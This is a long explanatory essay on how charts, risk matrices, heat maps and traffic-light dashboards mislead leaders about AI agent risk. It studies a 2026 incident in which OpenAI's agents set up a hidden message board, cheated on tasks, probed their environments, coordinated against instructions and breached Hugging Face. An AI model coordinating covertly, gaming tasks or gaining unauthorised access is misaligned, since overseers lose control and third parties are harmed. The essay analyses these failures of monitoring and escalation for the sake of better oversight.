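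Common business charts make this easy to miss because a bar or line chart usually shows each group's rate without its size, and a pie chart shows the sizes without the rates. Armstrong and Wattenberg designed a "comet chart" that shows both. Each group appears as a streak running from its old size and rate to its new ones. They meant the chart for expert analysts, and a director seeing one for the first time would probably need help.

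Drilling down into the data can also mislead. According to *Countering Simpson's Paradox with Counterfactuals*, a conference poster on data visualisation, the paradox can commonly occur in interactive displays that let people group and filter data freely. A manager who tries enough filters will eventually find one that reverses the trend, and may have no good reason to prefer the filtered view to the original.

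More detailed figures can also mislead. Suppose that in month two the agents do the same work in the same way as in month one, but staff reclassify 200 high-risk runs as low-risk. These runs had eight violations, a rate of four per cent. That is below the high-risk average and above the low-risk average, so moving them raises the high-risk rate from 10 to 11.5 per cent and the low-risk rate from 1 to 1.07 per cent. Both groups appear to have got worse, although only the labels have changed. The overall rate is more reliable here because relabelling doesn't affect it, and it stays at 1.9 per cent.

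Armstrong and Wattenberg therefore deny that any statistical technique can settle which figure is correct. The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. In the first example, an executive asking whether the agents are becoming less reliable should look at the two group rates. One asking how much trouble the company has to deal with should look at the number of violations, which rose by 83 per cent. Sometimes the most important question is why the mix changed.

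### Percentiles from separate teams

Group sizes also matter when a company combines figures from several teams. Averaging the two violation rates for month one would give 5.5 per cent, nearly three times the true rate of 1.9 per cent. An analyst can correct this by dividing total violations by total runs, but no such correction exists for percentiles.

P95 is the time within which 95 per cent of runs finish, and averaging it across teams can give the wrong combined figure. Suppose two teams complete 1,000 runs each, and every run takes either two minutes or 60. In team A, 1 per cent of runs take 60 minutes, so its P95 is two minutes. In team B, 8 per cent take 60 minutes, so its P95 is 60 minutes. The average of the two P95s is 31 minutes, a time that no run takes. But only 90 of the 2,000 runs, or 4.5 per cent, are slow, so the combined P95 is two minutes.

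If 4 per cent of team A's runs had taken an hour, its P95 would still be two minutes and team B's would still be 60. But 120 of the 2,000 runs, or 6 per cent, would now be slow, so the combined P95 would be 60 minutes. The team figures are the same in both cases but the combined P95 differs, so no formula can calculate it from those two figures alone. It could be anywhere from two to 60 minutes.

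A percentile marks a position in a sorted list, so finding one for two teams together requires merging their lists. *Histograms and summaries*, by the developers of the widely used monitoring system Prometheus, says that averaging percentiles produces "statistically nonsensical values". It recommends that each source count how many of its measurements fall within each of several ranges, such as under five minutes or five to 15 minutes. These counts can be added across any number of teams, and the software can then use the totals to estimate the percentile for all the teams together. Narrower ranges make the estimate more precise.

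Averaging percentiles of run times could make long runs look common when they are rare, or the reverse. This matters for safety as well as speed. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason, so unusually long runs are one thing a safety team should watch.

### Failures that come together

A daily average does not show whether agents fail one at a time or all at once. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is ten a day, whether or not the agents influence each other. But the variation around ten depends almost entirely on whether they influence each other.

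The mathematics is short. Score each agent 1 if it fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. With a failure probability p of 0.01, the variance of one agent's score is

σ² = p(1 − p) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

The variance of the total is the sum of the agents' individual variances plus a term, called the covariance, for every ordered pair of agents. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents, each pair contributes ρσ². Among N agents there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

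variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the agents are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 1,000 × 0.0099, or 9.9. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3. Most days would have between 7 and 13 failures, and days with more than 20 would occur less than once a year on average.

With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of agents, the variance is 9.9 × (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 999, and the standard deviation is about 32. This small correlation has a large effect because 1,000 agents form nearly a million ordered pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

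The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of ten must come from quiet days and occasional terrible ones. At least two very different patterns fit these figures:

| Pattern | Ordinary day | Bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | About 10 failures | Rarely above 20 | Not applicable |
| Correlation 0.1, clustered failures | None | About 109 failures | One day in 11 |
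| Correlation 0.1, rare total failure | About 9 failures | All 1,000 agents fail | One day in about 990 |

All three patterns average ten failures a day. With clustered failures, about half of all weeks would pass without a failure, and an executive who checked the dashboard in one of those weeks would see no reason to worry. With rare total failure, the executive could easily watch for two years, see about nine failures a day, and conclude that the agents were steady and independent. As in Anscombe's quartet, the two correlated patterns also share the same standard deviation, so adding it to the dashboard would not distinguish between them.

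Running more agents doesn't smooth out correlated failures. With 10,000 independent agents, the average is 100 failures a day and the standard deviation is 10, so the count varies less relative to its average than it would with fewer agents. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 315, still more than three times the average. A company that expands from 1,000 agents to 10,000 may therefore get ten times as many failures on its worst days.

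The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true figure for any company's agents could be much lower or higher. But it is probably not zero. Many agents run on the same model, so a situation that causes an error in one may cause it in all of them. Agents may also communicate, and they often depend on the same software and work on tasks from the same faulty batch, as in July.

A count of agents also doesn't show how much more they can do when they communicate. METR found that the agents on the board, in their attempts to cheat, reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. On a chart of success rates, an agent that failed for this reason would look like any other failure. METR also traced the instructions of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received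 an assignment that came from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to about a half, but even a sixth would be about 200 of the 1,200 agents. "About 700 agents attacked another company" is accurate, but it could describe 700 separate break-ins or one large operation, which call for different responses.

A company can check whether its agents' failures are correlated by using daily failure counts, which it probably already has. If the counts vary much more than the formula predicts for independent agents, something is making the agents fail together. The cause may be ordinary, such as a heavier workload on Mondays, and the test won't detect a rare total failure until one happens. Still, a chart of daily counts shows variation that a monthly average hides.

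### What only aggregates reveal

Aggregates are still useful despite these limits, because some problems are changes in how often something happens, which no single transcript can show. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour doubles during training, from one run in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Someone who reads 100 transcripts from the beginning and 100 from the end has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no examples at all. A count over a million runs at each stage would rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000, while chance would typically move either figure by less than 50. Even if the monitor also flagged 1,000 harmless runs by mistake at each stage, the rise from 2,000 to 3,000 would still be obvious.

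OpenAI's review after the July incident covered millions of runs from past training and testing. Looking at them together showed that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those training runs, agents also increasingly probed parts of their computer environment that were unrelated to their task. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a program's code. OpenAI notes that people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. Many of these cases would have looked harmless on their own, and a careful reader could reasonably have reviewed dozens of such transcripts without flagging any.

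The finding about the 198 unsolved tasks is also an aggregate. One agent's transcript would show that the agent was stuck on a hard task, but not that nearly all the tasks on the board were ones no model had solved. Grouping the runs in a more revealing way and totaling them again can often correct a misleading total.

It is hard to know which grouping to ask for. OpenAI says hindsight helped it find the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. By then it knew that agents had shared data with each other and struggled with impossible tasks, so it could count those things. A company that has not yet had a serious incident has to guess what to count, and its executives will see trends only in the behaviours it chose.

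## Heat maps, risk matrices and traffic lights

Dashboards often colour their figures so that a busy reader can find problems without studying every number. Somebody has to decide in advance which values should look alarming, and readers seldom see those decisions. People also use the name "heat map" for two quite different displays, which adds to the confusion.

An activity heat map shows what software has measured, such as the number of errors each team's agents made in each hour, with darker cells for higher numbers. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, coloured according to people's judgements about what might happen, so a red cell can stand for an event that has never occurred. An executive who confuses the two might mistake those judgements for measurements, or assume that a pale activity map means the company faces little risk.

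### Activity heat maps

*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), a paper on comparing methods of anonymising data, describes a heat map as a table of values drawn as colour intensities. The designer's choices of cell width, colour scale and whether to adjust the values first can each hide a hot spot or create one.

The table below uses invented data to show how many agent actions a company's security controls blocked over six hours. Cells are pale for up to four blocked actions, medium for five to nine, and dark for ten or more.

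| Team | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 pale | 0 pale | 1 pale | **16 dark** | 0 pale | 0 pale |
| Support | 6 medium | 7 medium | 5 medium | 6 medium | 7 medium | 5 medium |
| Research | 2 pale | 3 pale | 2 pale | 3 pale | 2 pale | 2 pale |

Something happened in payments at noon, and nobody could miss it. Here are the same data in three-hour cells, with the same colour boundaries applied to the hourly average:

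| Team | 09:00 to 12:00 | 12:00 to 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.7 pale | 5.3 medium |
| Support | 6.0 medium | 6.0 medium |
| Research | 2.3 pale | 2.3 pale |

The hot spot has gone. Payments now looks slightly calmer in the afternoon than support, which had an ordinary day.

Hourly cells would not always have caught the burst either. If the 16 blocked actions had come between 12:40 and 13:20, half before 13:00 and half after, two neighbouring cells would each have held eight, and both would have been medium. Very narrow cells can fail too. Sixteen blocks a minute apart would put one in each of 16 one-minute cells, all of them pale unless the designer had also lowered the colour boundaries. A sensible width depends on how long the trouble lasts, which the designer may not know.

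Normalising the values (adjusting them before colouring) also changes the map. Suppose the support agents complete 600 runs an hour, the payments agents 200 and the research agents 20. Per 100 runs, support has about one blocked action, payments has eight at noon, and research has between 10 and 15 all day. Research would then be the darkest row. The choice between rates and counts again depends on what the reader wants to know, but with only 20 runs an hour, one extra blocked action raises research's rate by five per 100 runs.

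Another common adjustment, which *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* uses in its own heat map, stretches the values so that they run from zero to one:

scaled value = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

This is useful for putting measures with different units on one map, but the result depends on where the minimum and maximum come from. If the software takes them from the whole grid, the burst in payments scores 1, support's busiest hours score 0.44 and research's score 0.19. If it takes them from each row, research's hours with three blocked actions also score 1, and its hours with two score 0. The map would then have five cells in the darkest colour, spread over all three teams, and two of them would be that dark because of one extra blocked action.

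A single bad value can also distort the scale. If a logging fault recorded 160 blocked actions in another cell, the genuine 16 would score 0.1 and be barely visible. If the software recalculates the scale every day, the busiest cell is always the darkest, even on a day when the worst hour had three blocked actions. Fixed boundaries avoid these problems and let the reader compare days. But the top band has no upper limit, so with the boundaries in the table above, ten blocked actions look the same as 700. Moving the start of the dark colour from ten to seven would also turn two of support's normal hours dark.

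The choice of colours can also affect how people judge risk. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports evidence of a "dark-is-more" bias, a tendency to read darker colours as higher risk. It followed up an earlier study in which participants underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map used transparency to show levels of risk. Both studies used hazard maps, and people may read a company dashboard differently. Still, if a designer uses pale yellow for the worst cells because it stands out against a black screen, executives may underestimate the risk in those cells.

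### Trust scores for AI agents

Collibra, which sells software for keeping track of data and AI systems, already offers a heat map of this kind for AI governance. It is part of the *AI Command Center Agents dashboard* and shows the distribution of "AI Trust Scores" across a company's agents. The dashboard uses operational signals from Databricks, a platform on which companies build and run data and AI systems. Hovering over a cell shows a precise breakdown, and clicking it lists the agents it represents, with each one's owner and trust score.

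This makes it much easier to trace a colour to a named agent and a person who can answer for it. But a trust score measures the agents' behaviour less directly than a count of blocked actions does, because someone has to decide which signals to trust and how much each should contribute. Collibra doesn't explain in its description of the dashboard how the score combines the signals, where the score bands begin and end, or what makes a cell darker. If darkness stands for the number of agents in a cell, a single agent with a very poor score would produce one of the palest cells on the map.

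The figures also depend on the user's permissions. Collibra warns that the dashboard covers only the assets a user is allowed to view, so different users may see different numbers. A chief executive and a head of security could open the same page and see different heat maps, and the one with fewer permissions might see no low-scoring agents.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

To make a risk matrix, people list what could go wrong, judge how likely and how severe each event would be, and place each event in a cell with a preassigned colour. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, includes the risk matrix and calls it a heat map. It suggests scoring likelihood and severity from one to five and multiplying the two, so managers can concentrate on the highest scores. In its example,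 likelihood 1 means a chance below 1 per cent and likelihood 5 a chance above 90 per cent. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and severity 5 is a death or more than $10 million of damage.

With these definitions, an AI system that will almost certainly annoy its users scores 5 × 1 = 5. One with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $20 million of damage also scores 5 (1 × 5), although its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $100,000. The scores only rank the categories. Severity 5 is worse than severity 1, but the definitions don't make it five times worse, so the product has no clear meaning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which develops a way to score such warnings and applies it to a rainfall forecast for Sydney, also rejects multiplying certainty by severity as inconsistent with a coherent use of the matrix.

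The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger than the other. Worse, a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

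A grid with only four cells is enough to show this. Let probability and loss each run from zero to one, with one as the worst loss the company can imagine, and split both at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if both values are above the split, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Now take two hazards from AI agents:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
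| Agent deletes a live database | 0.125 | 0.625 | Medium | 0.078 |
| Agents send out wrong invoices | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

A manager who starts with the highest-rated hazard would deal with the database first, but the expected loss from the invoices is 1.8 times as large. The matrix ranks the two wrongly because it rates the database loss, which is just over the threshold, the same as a much larger loss, and rates its very low probability the same as a probability of 0.49.

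These two hazards are not a freak pair. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain that Cox considered hazards that become rarer as they become more severe, according to the rule

frequency = z − severity

Both hazards in the table fit this rule with z = 0.75. The expected loss of any such hazard is therefore severity × (0.75 − severity). The matrix rates these hazards low when their severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the expected loss is always above 0.125. It rates all the others medium, and their expected loss is always below 0.125. So whenever a manager uses the matrix to compare a medium hazard with a low one from this group, the ranking is wrong. A coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox describes matrices as "worse than useless" in such cases.

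Vatanpour and colleagues think that severe hazards are usually rarer because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. The same is probably true of companies that run AI agents. For example, an agent may need a person's approval to move a million dollars but not to send an email.

It is less clear how often this error occurs with real hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix put the infections in broadly the right order. Every infection it rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every one it rated low. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to add four invented infections that fitted the general pattern of the data. Two of these were rated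 medium although their risk was well below that of a real virus rated low.

The real data did confirm that a single colour can cover very different risks. The largest risk in the green cells was about 1,000 times the smallest. The test was small and the researchers judged severity themselves, but it suggests that executives should worry more about very different risks sharing a colour than about smaller risks being rated above larger ones.

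### Rules for colouring the grid

If a matrix can't rank everything correctly, it should at least keep the largest risks apart from the smallest. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a practitioner's blog post, explains the three rules that Cox proposed:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- If probability and loss both rise, a risk must not jump from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.
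- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least in the red and green cells.

Cox limited the last rule to the extreme colours because no grid can satisfy it everywhere. On a graph of probability against loss, the points with an expected loss of 0.2, for example, form a curve that slopes downwards, since a smaller loss needs a higher probability to give the same product. The edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells. For the same reason, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. The curve through the middle of that edge would pass through both cells, so some risks in the green cell would be larger than some in the red cell.

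Only one pattern for a three-by-three grid in three colours satisfies these modest rules. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

Under Cox's rules, the bottom right corner of a matrix with equal cells has to be green. That cell holds the most severe losses with a probability of up to one in three, and it has to be green because it includes severe losses with almost no chance of happening. A one-in-three chance of the worst loss the company can imagine, with an expected loss of 0.33, would therefore appear green. A hazard with a probability and loss of 0.34 each would appear yellow, although its expected loss is only about 0.12. Few boards would like this, because a green corner looks reckless, but a company that paints it red to express its fear of disasters breaks Cox's rules. Finer divisions at the low end of the probability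 scale would help, as would writing the estimated probability and loss in the cell, which makes the colour less important.

### What people do with the matrix

Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues later ran two randomised experiments on the more basic question of whether people can read them, published as *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). Participants, who were representative of the British public by age and sex, answered questions about hypothetical flood risks.

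In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more in likelihood. People with the standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the logarithmic matrix averaged 7.75, significantly better than those with the text but only by about half a question.

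Scores were low in every group, probably in part because of the scales. Each likelihood category in the matrix stood for chances about five times as high as the one before. The step from category 4 to category 5 was therefore far larger than the step from 1 to 2, but readers who see labels 1 to 5 tend to assume equal steps.

The second experiment tested a simple remedy on 1,273 people. Half saw the usual labels, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18, a large effect by the usual conventions (Cohen's f = 0.41). Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could easily work out from the new labels. Without those questions, the effect was still substantial (f = 0.34).

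The drawing mattered much less than the labels. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read a paragraph of text scored 10.9 and people who saw a standard matrix scored 10.3. The standard matrix had a small advantage over text when Sutherland and colleagues included some easier questions, such as which risk was more likely. Each display showed only one or two risks, and the researchers acknowledge that a picture may be more useful to a committee with 30 risks to consider. But on this evidence, a company that wants its directors to understand a matrix should start by changing the numbers on its axes.

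The results also count against multiplying scores on a one-to-five scale. If each likelihood category is five times as probable as the one below it, moving a risk from likelihood 4 to likelihood 5 multiplies its probability by about five but raises its score by only a quarter.

Members of the same research group at Cambridge studied the effect of colour separately. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet for people who use matrices, summarises what they found. Participants were biased towards decisions that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

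On the four-cell grid, this bias could lead a company to choose a much less effective safeguard. Suppose the company can afford only one of two safeguards, each against a hazard with a loss of 0.9. The first cuts the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, which moves the hazard from red to amber and reduces the expected loss by 0.09. The second cuts the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, which reduces the expected loss by 0.36, four times as much, but leaves the hazard red. An executive who has to report progress to a board will be tempted to buy the first because only that one moves a hazard out of red.

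The leaflet appeared while the colour studies were still under review, and it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the bias. It is a reason to be cautious about colour, but a company can't use it to estimate how much colour will worsen its decisions.

### The case for keeping the matrix

People who use matrices can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they never meant the grid to calculate risk. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix promotes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. A matrix can also keep a workshop on track and focus decision-makers on the most important risks. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues confirmed Cox's concern in principle but reached a similar position to Talbot's. They would still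 use a matrix to inform decisions, though not to drive them, because building one can make staff think about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are.

Others argue that a good matrix need not involve multiplication. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman objected that probability and impact are ranges of possible values, so multiplying two single numbers is a mistake. His manned spaceflight programme defined five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion, and a risk board gathered data on every active risk. The blog's author largely agreed, but replied that such effort makes sense for spaceflight and that many ordinary projects will keep using a quick formula. An AI company could follow Alleman's approach by defining a severity level as "an agent gained access to another company's systems", which is much clearer than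 "major".

The argument that a risk matrix is useful because it prompts discussion is persuasive for the people who take part, but weaker for an executive who receives only the finished grid. Engineers who have spent an hour debating whether an agent might leak customer data know how unsure they are and where they disagree, but the board sees only a dot in a yellow cell. A note beside each important risk, giving the range of estimates and the main disagreement, would preserve some of that information.

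Even a well-informed reader can't add the cells up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard for risk assessment, which warns that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A board might feel reassured by 40 green risks from AI agents, although several of them could have the same cause and happen together. A risk's colour also doesn't show where money would do the most good because, as Cox points out, the value of a countermeasure also depends on what it costs and how well it works. Removing a yellow risk for $10,000 may be a better use of money than slightly reducing a red one for $5 million.

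### Traffic lights and chance

A traffic-light status is a red, amber or green mark that shows which side of a threshold a measure is on. Like an activity heat map, it is based on a measurement, but it gives an executive even less information. If the light turns red above 12 violations a month, it looks the same for 13 violations as for 700.

It can also turn red when nothing has changed. Suppose a company's agents make ten unauthorised data transfers a month on average, and the transfers are independent of each other. The number in any one month then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k transfers as

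P(k) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ ÷ k!

The probabilities from zero to 12 add up to 0.79, so the light is red purely by chance in the other 21 per cent of months. The company should expect two or three red months a year, with a 94 per cent chance of at least one. An amber light for 11 or 12 transfers would come on in another fifth of months, so an unchanging system would regularly show all three colours.

This misleads managers about what works. After a red light caused by chance, the next month has a 79 per cent probability of being back below the threshold, whatever anyone does. A manager who sends a stern email after each red light will therefore usually see an improvement, and may well conclude that the email caused it.

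Hospitals have used these displays for years, and their experience suggests that senior people do react this way. *From stoplight reports to time series* (2017), an editorial in a medical journal, describes a hospital chief executive who congratulated the head of infection control when monthly cases of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, fell from four to two. A couple of months later cases rose from two to four, and the chief executive wrote to express serious concern and ask for an explanation. If the hospital averaged three cases a month, chance alone would produce two or fewer in 42 per cent of months and four or more in 35 per cent, so both changes may have been random variation.

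*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, found traffic-light colours in all five board dashboards that had a summary table of indicators. Many interviewees worried about red or orange flags caused by unrealistic targets. One described a board alarmed by an apparent deterioration that was only ordinary variation, when the hospital had few resources to spare.

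Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but the light then misses more of the real changes. The table shows how often it would be red at two different thresholds:

| True monthly average | Red above 12 | Red above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 21% of months | 3% of months |
| 13 | 54% of months | 16% of months |
| 15 | 73% of months | 34% of months |

With the higher threshold, the light would stay green in two months out of three even after unauthorised transfers had risen by half. No threshold for a single month's count avoids both problems. A run of monthly figures is more informative, especially on a control chart, which marks how far the count would vary by chance.

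The problem grows with the number of lights. If a dashboard has 20 independent measures and each has a one-in-five chance of a false red each month, about four will typically be red, and all 20 will be green only about one month in 100. A company could combine them into a single light for the board, but if that light takes the worst colour, it will be red almost permanently and people will stop looking at it. If it takes the most common colour, it will nearly always be green, and one measure could stay red for a year without affecting it.

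Managers often just need to know whether the company has met a target. A threshold is the right tool when the limit itself matters. If a contract allows 12 late payments a month, the thirteenth breaks it, even if it happened by chance. The same applies to actions that agents must never take, such as entering another company's systems. The threshold for these should be zero, and someone should read the transcript when the light turns red.

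## How warnings reach leaders, or fail to

A warning helps only if the person who sees it understands it and can act on it. In a large company, a warning about AI agents usually passes through several steps before it reaches leaders. Software raises an alert, an engineer on call decides how urgent it is, a team summarizes its week, and a manager combines the team summaries into a report for the leadership. After the July incident, OpenAI published a detailed chronology of its own warnings. Some of its staff had noticed the agents' message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

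### From alert to leadership report

In a hypothetical case, software detects at two in the morning that an agent is contacting a computer unrelated to its task. The alert gives the time, the agent and the rule it broke, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. The software would not have sent an alert if nobody had written a rule about that computer.

The engineer on call then triages the alert, deciding how serious it is and who needs to deal with it. She finds that the agent is part of a test of hacking skills, writes "test activity, no action needed" and closes the alert. She is right about where the activity came from, but nobody has asked whether an agent in that test should have been able to reach the computer. Because she is looking at a single alert, she is also unlikely to know that a colleague closed a similar one last Tuesday.

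On Friday her team reports that it received 40 alerts, closed 39 and is investigating one. A manager reading this can't tell that three of the 39 involved the same odd behaviour, or that the engineer had doubts about the one she handled. The leadership report covers a dozen teams and marks security green.

Even conscientious staff can lose many warnings this way. If a serious warning has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of the four steps, it has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the leadership. With three such warnings, the chance that at least one gets through is 79 per cent if they fail independently. Often they won't, because an engineer who thinks one strange test is harmless will probably think the same about the next.

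### What OpenAI's staff noticed

The message board began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The table shows the main signals that followed, as OpenAI describes them.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Leaders of incident response still do not know about the board in early July |
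| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity, which responders trace to a test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | The service hosting the board fails, and a monitoring alert follows | Staff open a security incident, take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | None reported | Tests of hacking skills resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
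| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity involving access to internal systems | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The most instructive alert came on 27 June. Responders linked it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws, and found that agents in the test were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

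The failure on 4 July got a much stronger response. The service had collapsed under the volume of agent activity, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. On 5 July they took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, and by the end of 6 July they had blocked the known flaws. Rebuilding the service cleared the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day.

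When Hugging Face announced its incident on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Even after the alert on 19 July, staff did not at first see a connection. They made the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

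### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI explains the decisions of early July by saying that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Telling leaders about the board would fix only the first problem, because a leader who knows that agents leave each other notes may still think of it as a curiosity until someone explains why it matters. The statement leaves open whether anyone tried to tell these leaders, or whether they received a report that mentioned the board near the end.

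They did not know about the board on 6 July, so the incident looked like an ordinary security fault. Agents had taken control of a service, and staff had found the flaw, fixed it and told the supplier. Restarting the tests was reasonable on those facts. But agents that were supposed to work alone had been using the board to share methods for weeks. A leader who knew this would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would find somewhere else to communicate.

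Fortune's earlier article *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which reported on a talk by OpenAI executives, says that the company discovered the messages in early July, shut down the operation and revoked the agents' ability to post. This is hard to reconcile with leaders not knowing that the board existed. Perhaps the responders had seen the messages and their superiors had not, or perhaps Fortune mistook the closure of the damaged service for a deliberate closure of the board. OpenAI's later account is probably more reliable because it is more specific.

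The phrase "OpenAI discovered" is part of the problem because it doesn't specify who at the company knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly states that the company "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI itself says only that an internal team observed instances of disallowed access. One team's knowledge may be enough to make a company responsible, but it doesn't mean that the person who decides whether to restart a test has been told.

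It is less clear what the most senior people knew. OpenAI says teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the response was under way, and that a committee of its board provides independent oversight of safety and security. It does not say when the executives or the committee first heard of the message board.

### Where the warnings got lost

A warning can fail because nobody can see it, because the people who see it misjudge it, because they don't pass it on, or because nobody has the authority to act. OpenAI's account contains some evidence for all four causes, though it is stronger for some than for others.

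The way information was displayed was part of the problem, but OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on the tests involved in the incident, so no dashboard could have shown its results for them. The software read the reasoning of many of OpenAI's agents for signs of misbehaviour. Forlini fairly concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests. But this can't explain the events of late May or 27 June, when staff did see what the agents were doing.

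The 27 June decision looks mainly like an error of interpretation. The alert concerned hacking-like behaviour and came from a test of hacking, so an on-call engineer could easily assume that the test explained it. But the test was meant to measure whether each agent could solve its own task, and neither the task nor the test required agents to organise among themselves. OpenAI accepts that staff did not yet understand the wider implications of the board. It has not published the on-call staff's reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they considered the question.

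The evidence of a failure to escalate is stronger. Members of one team knew about the board in May and responders knew about it in June, but the leaders handling a serious incident on the same service in July did not. OpenAI acknowledges "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". A sentence in the incident notes, or a shared list of strange agent behaviour, would have been enough to connect the earlier observations with the outage.

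It is harder to judge who had the authority to act. Somebody clearly had the power to take a whole service offline on 5 July. But the account of 27 June, when on-call staff "advised", doesn't identify who would have made the decision if they had wanted to stop the run. OpenAI now intends to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve its return, which suggests that this was unclear before. It is also building tools to halt tests quickly across the company, so part of the problem may have been practical, since an engineer with permission to stop a test can still need hours to find everywhere it is running.

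Misinterpretation and poor escalation therefore account for most of what happened before 7 July, and each made the other worse. Staff who think a behaviour is harmless have no reason to report it, and leaders who never hear of it can't correct them.

### Hindsight and its critics

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's shorter summary says that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the summary that staff or their procedures fell short.

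Neither goes as far as The Next Web's headline, which implies that the signals were enough to prevent the breach. An earlier response might still have come too late or fixed the wrong thing, as the one on 5 July did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is closer to the evidence, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, a system that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company tested. Separate software that detects dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because such software would probably flag much of any hacking test, including the work of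 agents that kept to their task. That is why OpenAI had switched such safeguards off when measuring what the models could do.

OpenAI's more relevant claim is that the current version of its software for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved the software's ability to find this kind of behaviour during its investigation, after learning what had happened, and does not make clear how far the current version benefits from those improvements. It also gives no false-positive rate. An alert in July would also have helped only if the people receiving it had responded better than they did to the one in June.

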